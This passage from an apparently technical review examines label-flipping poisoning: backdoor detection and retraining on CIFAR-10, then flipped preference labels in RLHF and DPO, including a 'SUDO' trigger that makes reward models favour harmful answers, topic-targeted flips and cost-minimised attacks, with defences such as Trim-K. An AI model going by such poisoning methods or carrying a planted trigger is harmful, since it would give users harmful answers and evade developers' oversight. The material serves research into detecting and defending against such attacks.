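The network's final step can only draw flat boundaries through the last hidden layer's features, so the network can answer "cat" for a relabelled dog only if training moves that dog's features to the cats' side. Its neighbours there are labelled "cat", so the check finds nothing wrong. Jha and colleagues had seen the relabelled pictures start to merge with the target class in this way. Probes of earlier layers might still separate the true classes, as Ketha and Ramaswamy's did for random errors, but Dey and Islam tested only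 the last hidden layer.

The clean-label network is a control rather than a defence, because an owner who had correct labels would not need an audit. The frozen encoder is a realistic option because the attacker's labels never affect its features.

The poisoned network's loss was better than its features for detecting the flipped labels. Ranking pictures from highest to lowest loss gave an AUROC of 0.893 for the truck attack and 0.757 for the dog attack. By this measure, the flips look more like stray wrong labels than like triggered pictures. Searching for *low* loss would reverse the ranking and score 0.107 and 0.243, although losses from early in training might give a different result. Even so, to catch 90% of the flips by removing high-loss pictures, the owner would have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled pictures in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack.

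Independent features do not help every detector. Activation clustering splits the pictures with a given label into two groups and looks for a suspicious minority. It does not check whether the label fits. Within the pictures labelled "cat", it scored 0.903 on the poisoned network's features but 0.122 on the frozen encoder's. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) had found that poisoned pictures cluster together in the features of a network trained with labels and scatter when the network is trained without them. Activation clustering relies on this clustering, which makes the neighbour check work less well.

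### Retraining on what is left

A detector matters to the owner only if the network trained on the remaining data is safer. Dey and Islam's best detector compares each picture with the average features of each class. Let $z_i$ be the picture's features and $\mu_c$ the average for pictures with the recorded label $c$, both scaled to length one. The score is

$$p_i = \max_c\,(z_i \cdot \mu_c) - z_i \cdot \mu_{\tilde{y}_i},$$

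which measures how much better some other class fits the picture than its recorded class does. Flipped examples distort these averages, so the detector drops the 20% of each class farthest from its average and computes the averages again. This *prototype check* then ranks all the pictures.

The owner still has to decide how many pictures to delete without knowing how many labels are wrong. Dey and Islam counted the pictures whose labels disagreed with most of their 20 neighbours, and deleted that many from the top of the prototype ranking. They compared the result with SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned network's features for statistical outliers within each class. Jha and colleagues recommended SPECTRE after it reduced FLIP's success rate to 1.7%, while two older defences left it at 79% and 86%. All figures below are averages over three training runs.

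| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype check | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype check | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

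A network trained on correct labels assigns the attacker's label to 0.1% of triggered trucks and 6.1% of triggered dogs. The prototype check therefore removed the truck backdoor, and clean accuracy came within half a percentage point of the 92.6% reached with correct labels. The check removed most, but not all, of the dog backdoor.

SPECTRE also stopped the truck attack, but to catch 90% of the flipped labels it deleted 8,555 correctly labelled pictures, compared with 69 for the prototype check. In the dog attack, SPECTRE never reached 90%, even after deleting half of every class, while the prototype check reached it after deleting 2,082 correctly labelled pictures. The 90% mark is useful for comparing detectors, but an owner who doesn't know which labels are wrong can't aim for it.

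SPECTRE works much better when the owner already knows which class the attack targets. Given that the target is "cat", it would catch 83% of the flips in the dog attack but also delete 1,739 correct pictures, which is roughly competitive. The tests in *SCR* (2026), a paper on another detector, give SPECTRE both the target class and the number of poisoned examples, so its results there are better than a real owner could expect. SPECTRE's scores are also comparable only within a class. When Dey and Islam first applied a single cut-off to all classes, 2,372 of its 2,728 deletions fell outside the class that contained nearly all the flips, and it caught 23% of the flips. The same number of deletions within that class would have caught about 80%. Dey and Islam discarded those first results and had SPECTRE delete the same share of every class.

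The frozen encoder also saves time. Running it over the whole dataset took about 8% as long as training the network once, whereas SPECTRE needs a full training run on the poisoned labels before it can start.

### How a better detection score can leave a worse model

Dey and Islam also tested Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors that compares each recorded label with predicted class probabilities. They gave it the same frozen features and had every detector delete 2,728 pictures in the dog attack. The table ranks the detectors by AUROC. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average share of flips among the top-ranked pictures as the owner moves down the list, and a random ranking would score about 0.03. The neighbour margin is a variant of the neighbour check that uses degrees of similarity, not just a count.

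| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour margin | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour check | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototype check | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The detector with the lowest AUROC left by far the safest network. AUROC is misleading here because correct labels greatly outnumber flipped ones. At an AUROC of 0.967, the average flip still ranks below 3.3% of the 48,500 correctly labelled pictures, or about 1,600, which is more than the total number of flips. AUROC also counts differences in rank too far down the list for any deletion to reach. The prototype check ranks 90% of the flips below at most about 2,100 correct pictures, but the remaining 10% are so far down the list that they lower its AUROC. Those flips would escape deletion whether they ranked 5,000th or 40,000th.

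AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the list and predicts the outcome better, but not perfectly. The neighbour margin scores higher than the neighbour check on both measures, yet it left a slightly more vulnerable network in both attacks. These gaps are about three percentage points, and repeated runs of the prototype check in the dog attack varied by about as much, so the reversals are weak evidence. The gap between Confident Learning and the prototype check is more than ten times as large.

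The number of flipped labels a detector catches is not enough to establish how safe the network is, because a small number of remaining flips can sustain a backdoor. In Jha and colleagues' truck attack, the 500 most useful flips were enough for a success rate of 87%. A detector could find 1,000 of 1,500 flips and still leave a strong backdoor if the 500 it missed were the most useful to the attacker.

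The scores also only partly support the audit's main claim, that the choice of features matters more than the choice of detector. In the dog attack, switching the neighbour check from the poisoned network's features to the frozen encoder's raised its AUPRC from 0.05 to 0.35. Replacing it with the prototype check on the same frozen features raised the AUPRC to 0.73, a slightly larger gain. No detector that compares pictures with their labels worked well on the poisoned features, but on the frozen encoder's features, the choice of detector mattered about as much as the choice of features had.

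### Why the audit removed one backdoor and only weakened three

The audit covered two more attacks, which labelled cars "truck" and cats "dog". To explain the different outcomes, Dey and Islam counted how many pictures of the attacked class would look correctly labelled with the attacker's label. A picture counts if at least half of its neighbours in the frozen encoder's features already have that label.

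| Attack | Pictures that would look correctly labelled | AUPRC of the prototype check | Attack success, undefended | Attack success after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

No truck resembles a deer closely enough to pass as one, so every truck labelled "deer" stands out. Some dogs resemble cats, and comparing them with similar pictures cannot show that their labels are wrong. The number of such lookalikes separates the attack that the audit removed from the three that it only weakened, and the flipped labels were harder to find where there were more lookalikes. But the number does not predict how much of an attack survives. The dog attack has nearly four times as many lookalikes as the car attack, and the audit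 left both with almost the same success rate.

There is little evidence for a clean separation, because 29 of the 90 possible class pairs have a count of zero and Dey and Islam trained networks for only one of those 29. An owner also could not use the count to check a suspect dataset, because calculating it requires correct labels.

The audit used one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and one number of flips. The encoder, DINOv2, was also well suited to this kind of picture. With correct training labels, a simple comparison of neighbours in its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The features might separate classes much less clearly on medical scans or satellite images, which Dey and Islam did not test. An attacker who knows which audit the owner will use can also weaken the audit considerably.

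### When ordinary wrong labels are present too

Accidental label errors in real datasets might hide a backdoor or make it easier to find. In *BackdoorMBTI*, a set of benchmarks for images, text and audio, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed a random 25% of the labels and poisoned 10% of the data. The label errors did not weaken the attacks. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, for example, the success rate was 94.9% both with and without the label errors. This fits the arithmetic of shared triggers, since random errors have no common pattern to compete with the trigger.

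Detection seemed to improve with label noise. Across two detectors and twelve attacks, the average share of examples correctly classified as clean or poisoned rose from 62.8% to 68.2%. A difference this large would be unlikely if label noise had no effect ($p = 0.012$). Yu and colleagues conclude that the defences benefit from label noise.

Their detailed results support this much less clearly. The detector STRIP blends an input with others and flags it if the network's answer stays unusually certain. Its accuracy against an ultrasonic audio trigger rose from 40% to 95%, and this one case accounts for more than two fifths of the average rise. Activation clustering on images accounts for nearly another two fifths. Its accuracy against the patch trigger rose from 54% to 64%, but the share of poisoned images it caught fell from 45% to 34%.

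When most of the data is clean, a detector can become more accurate just by flagging fewer pictures. With 10% poison, a detector that flags nothing is right 90% of the time. The reported figures imply that activation clustering flagged about 45% of the clean pictures without label noise and 33% with it, and almost exactly the same shares of the poisoned pictures. It therefore did no better than chance in either case, and its accuracy improved only because it flagged fewer pictures. The safer conclusion is that random label errors did not protect the owner from these attacks and had no consistent effect on detection.

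A newer paper, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), studies a detector that uses a small set of trusted examples to inspect a finished network. The detector remained reliable with up to 30% of those examples mislabelled. This is useful to an owner whose trusted examples are imperfect, but the result does not show how errors in the network's training data affect detection.

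Detectors can also raise false alarms on data with no added errors. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that a detector based on a network's features could flag about 3% of clean CIFAR-10 data, depending only on the random seed used in training.

Accidental errors could cause more trouble for an audit that looks for labels that don't fit, because the audit doesn't distinguish them from planted ones. The most accurate version of CIFAR-10N that Li, Fan and colleagues examined has about 4,500 wrong labels, three times as many as FLIP planted. An owner who deleted 3,000 pictures from such a dataset might remove mostly accidental errors and leave enough planted labels for a backdoor. Dey and Islam did not test the audit on data with both kinds of error. Annotators also tend to confuse similar classes, and the audit was weakest on labels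 swapped between those.

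## Flipped preference labels in language-model training

Many of the labels used to turn a language model into an assistant record a judgement, so people can disagree about them in a way they wouldn't about a truck labelled "deer". An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the one they think is better. A flipped label records the other answer as the better one.

Developers use these comparisons in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they first train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,a)$. They model the probability that annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ as $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))$. The language model then writes its own answers and learns to raise their scores, with a penalty for straying from a reference model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the language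 model's probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, measured against a reference model.

### What one flip does in DPO

Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same for the reference model. Let $o$ be $+1$ if the label favours $a$ and $-1$ if it favours $b$. The DPO loss for one comparison is

$$\ell = \ln\left(1+e^{-of}\right), \qquad f = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right],$$

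where the constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model keeps to the reference. This is the logistic loss from the linear classifier, with $f$ as the score.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (May 2026), Yang and colleagues study a *log-linear policy*, a simplified language model that gives each answer a fixed list of features $\psi(x,a)$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,a)}$. The factor that makes the probabilities add up to one is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the score. The score is then $f = \beta(\theta \cdot d - c)$, where $d = \psi(x,a) - \psi(x,b)$ and $c$ is a constant from the reference model. Apart from the constant, this is the linear classifier's score for the input $\beta d$. The two probabilities cancel as they did for the linear classifier, so flipping the label from $+1$ to $-1$ changes the gradient by exactly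 $\beta d$, whatever the parameters $\theta$. A linear reward model gives the same result without the $\beta$.

For a general network, the shift is $\beta$ times the gradient of $\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \ln \pi_\theta(b \mid x)$, which changes as the network learns, as it does with class labels. In RLHF, a flip affects the language model only through the second stage of training, which the identity does not cover.

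In the log-linear case, an attacker who wants training to end at particular parameters must choose flips that shift the gradient enough to cancel the total gradient at those parameters. If that gradient has length $G$ and every feature vector has length at most one, each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips. For $G = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the minimum is 500 flips. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general. In a test with 50 real comparisons, a simple greedy search recovered all seven flips that Yang and colleagues had used to construct the target. Because they built the target to be reachable, the test does not show how many targets an attacker could reach.

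### Flips on a topic

Flipped labels can change how a model behaves on a topic or plant a backdoor that depends on a trigger in the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so a feature of the prompt alone cancels out of $d$. In both cases, the model therefore has to learn a combination of prompt and answer, such as "harmful answer to a prompt about this topic".

Targeting a topic is harder for an attacker than using a secret trigger, because honest annotators also label comparisons on that topic. If the model can't distinguish their comparisons from the attacker's, its preferences will match the proportions of the labels, so it comes to prefer the harmful answers only if the attacker flips more than half of the labels on the topic. Nobody else uses the secret trigger, so the attacker controls every label attached to it.

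Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tested a hypothetical dishonest training platform that searches a customer's data for comparisons involving hate speech and flips some or all of them. A reward model built on DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, was 65.7% accurate with clean labels, 63.7% with a quarter of the targeted comparisons flipped, and 59.1% with all of them flipped. For GPT-2, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.4%, though flipping half did slightly less damage than flipping a quarter. They report that the corrupted reward models steered language models towards undesirable behaviour on the targeted topic. A developer could discover this by testing the model on ordinary prompts about that topic.

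### Flips tied to a trigger

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), an early experiment on triggers, Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds the word "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. This relabelling attack changes the prompt as well as the label, but annotators for the dataset did write their own prompts. The dataset had about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic, and the models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

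The table gives the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scored the answer that people preferred above the other one.

| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
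| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A reward model that reversed every preference when the trigger was present would score about 25%, so the reversal was nearly complete at 5%. Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed.

The language model was harder to poison. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared in the final model only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned. It then worked on harmful topics that were not in the training data, while prompts without the trigger still got safe answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not produce such a general backdoor. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor worked poorly on other topics. Poisoning 3% was also enough if reinforcement learning ran for two passes, though the backdoor was less effective than with 5% in one pass. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign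 that the share of poisoned data matters more than how often the model is trained on it, whereas in pretraining the number of poisoned documents mattered most.

RLHF resists poisoning partly because the attacker supplies prompts but no answers in the second stage, so the model has to produce harmful answers itself before the reward model can reward them. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates poison because it already has to tolerate annotators who disagree. This explanation fits the results less well, because the reward model learns directly from the disputed labels and 212 poisoned comparisons were enough to corrupt it.

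DPO has no second stage, so it lacks this protection. Entezami and Naseh describe a later study, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO? Maybe More So Than You Think*, in which Pathmanathan and colleagues applied the same kind of trigger to DPO.

### The fewest flips that give the same reward model

In November 2025, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how cheaply an attacker could reach a chosen reward model. Let $d_i$ be the feature difference in comparison $i$ and $q_i$ the probability that its label favours the first answer. A reward model with fixed features and weights $w$ has the lowest expected loss when

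$$\sum_i \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\, d_i = \sum_i q_i\, d_i.$$

The labels enter only through the sum on the right, as they did in Patrini and colleagues' result for linear classifiers, so any two sets of labels with the same sum train the same reward model. Suppose four labels all favour the first answer. Three are for comparisons with difference $d$, and one is for a comparison with difference $3d$. Flipping that one label has the same effect as flipping the other three.

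Kusaka and colleagues turn this into a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. Given any planned attack, their method finds the smallest change to the labels that gives the same sum. The attacker can potentially avoid more label changes when comparisons far outnumber features.

There is also a minimum. Let $u$ be the part of the planned label change that the features can register, and let $z$ be any other change with the same effect. Then $u \cdot z = u \cdot u$, and $u \cdot z$ can't exceed the largest entry of $u$ times the total size of $z$. Therefore

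$$\sum_i |z_i| \ \ge\ \frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{\max_i |u_i|}.$$

If $u$ equals 0.1 on 1,000 comparisons and zero on the rest, any attack with the same effect requires at least 100 flips. The theory assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss and that the attacker can set label probabilities, whereas a real label must pick one response or the other. If the features also change during training, the minimum number of flips can be much lower.

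Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. They reduced the number of flips, then trained whole language models with DPO, including Phi-3.5-mini, which is newer than Llama 2. The attack used no trigger.

| Dataset and model | Reduction in flips | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
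| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 74,000 comparisons, the method reduced the number of flipped labels and the attack mostly kept its effect. The reduction was larger on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 comparisons, but the attack also got weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini, the attack lost half its effect for 30% fewer flips, so dropping flips at random might have worked as well. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

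### Dropping the comparisons that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) bases a defence on the constant shift. The length of the shift, $\beta\|d\|$, measures how much harm a flip could do. Swapping the two answers reverses $d$ but leaves its length unchanged, so a defender can calculate this score from labels that may already be corrupt. *Trim-K* deletes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores, and *Soft-Trim-K* gives them less weight, but neither method identifies which labels are false.

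The defender needs an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips. The proofs also assume a log-linear policy whose parameters stay within a bounded region during training. If $\delta$ is the highest score left after the defence removes the $K$ highest-scoring of $N$ comparisons, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the rest have 0.5, and $K = 100$. This bound is then about 0.056, compared with 0.2 without the defence.

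Deleting honest comparisons also shifts the gradient, by up to 0.25 in this example under the paper's general formula. With this added, the limit on the total shift is worse than the limit with no defence. The same holds in general, because the formula for deletion already includes the largest shift that $K$ flips could cause in the full dataset. The guarantee limits the damage, but only experiments can show whether trimming helps.

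Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, using a log-linear policy on 384 features from a frozen text encoder. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They either flipped labels at random, flipped those with the highest scores, or used a targeted attack that pushes the policy in the opposite direction from clean training. The table shows the KL divergence from a policy trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, where zero means identical behaviour. In the "penalty" rows, training also penalises moving away from the reference parameters.

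| Method | No flips | Random | Highest scores | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K works very well when the flipped comparisons are exactly the ones it removes, but against the targeted attack it does worse than no defence. There it deleted only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with almost 28,000 unflipped ones, and a quarter of the remaining labels were still false. Most of the improvement in that column comes from the penalty, and trimming reduces the divergence by a further 9%.

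Noise-corrected DPO, an earlier method by Chowdhury and colleagues, is the best defence against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. It assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability, here 30%. Random flips at that rate shrink the labels' combined push to $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$ of its size on average, so the method multiplies the push by 2.5 to restore it. When an attacker's flips have changed the direction of the push, this multiplication amplifies the attack.

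The zeros for Trim-K apply only if the defender knows there are no flips. A defender who deleted 48,000 comparisons from clean data would end up at 0.018, or 0.007 with soft trimming. The penalty does more damage than trimming. In smaller experiments on three datasets, a targeted attack that flipped 5% of labels moved ordinary DPO by 0.010–0.015, while every method with the penalty ended up 0.023–0.039 away, so the defence did more harm than the attack. The penalty helped reliably only when at least 20% of labels were flipped.

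Yang and colleagues also tried a policy with eight hidden units, again with 30% targeted flips. The pattern was similar: 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, 0.297 with trimming, and 0.115 with both. They did not test a full language model or a trigger. A trigger appears next to both answers, so triggered comparisons need not have unusually high scores.

### When annotators honestly disagree

An inspector can check an image label by looking at the picture, but a preference often has no true label to check against. In Kusaka and colleagues' theory, each label comes from one annotator drawn from a population. If 60% of the population prefer the first answer, an honest label will favour the second 40% of the time.

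Flipped preference labels are hard to find by looking for labels that don't fit, because a clean reward model also disagrees with many labels. Rando and Tramèr's clean model disagreed with about 27% of the test labels, and they call its accuracy very strong for this dataset. If a similar model checked all 42,500 comparisons, it would flag more than 11,000 of them, compared with the 212 that corrupted the reward model. High loss is no more reliable as a sign of tampering, because an honest but difficult comparison can also cause it, as Yang and colleagues note. Searching for harmful prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because safety training needs them.

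Adding annotators helps expose flipped labels only where people mostly agree. If 95% of annotators prefer one answer, a majority of five will favour the other about 0.1% of the time, so a second round of labelling would expose most flips. If only 60% prefer it, the majority will favour the other 32% of the time. In the log-linear model, the shift from a flip depends on the two answers' features, not on how many people agree about them. An attacker could therefore flip disputed comparisons, where nobody can show that the label is wrong, and would lose influence only to the extent that the disputed answers have similar features.

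Patterns across many labels are more informative than single labels, but they can also be ambiguous. If a tenth of annotators sincerely judge answers on a political topic differently from the rest, their labels will look like an attack on that topic. No detector can settle whether to train on those labels, because that depends on whose preferences the model should follow. Flips tied to a trigger are easier to judge, because nobody has an honest reason to reverse a preference over a meaningless word. But an inspector has to know which word to test, and Rando and Tramèr found that all seven strings they tried, including a single dollar sign, could corrupt the reward model.
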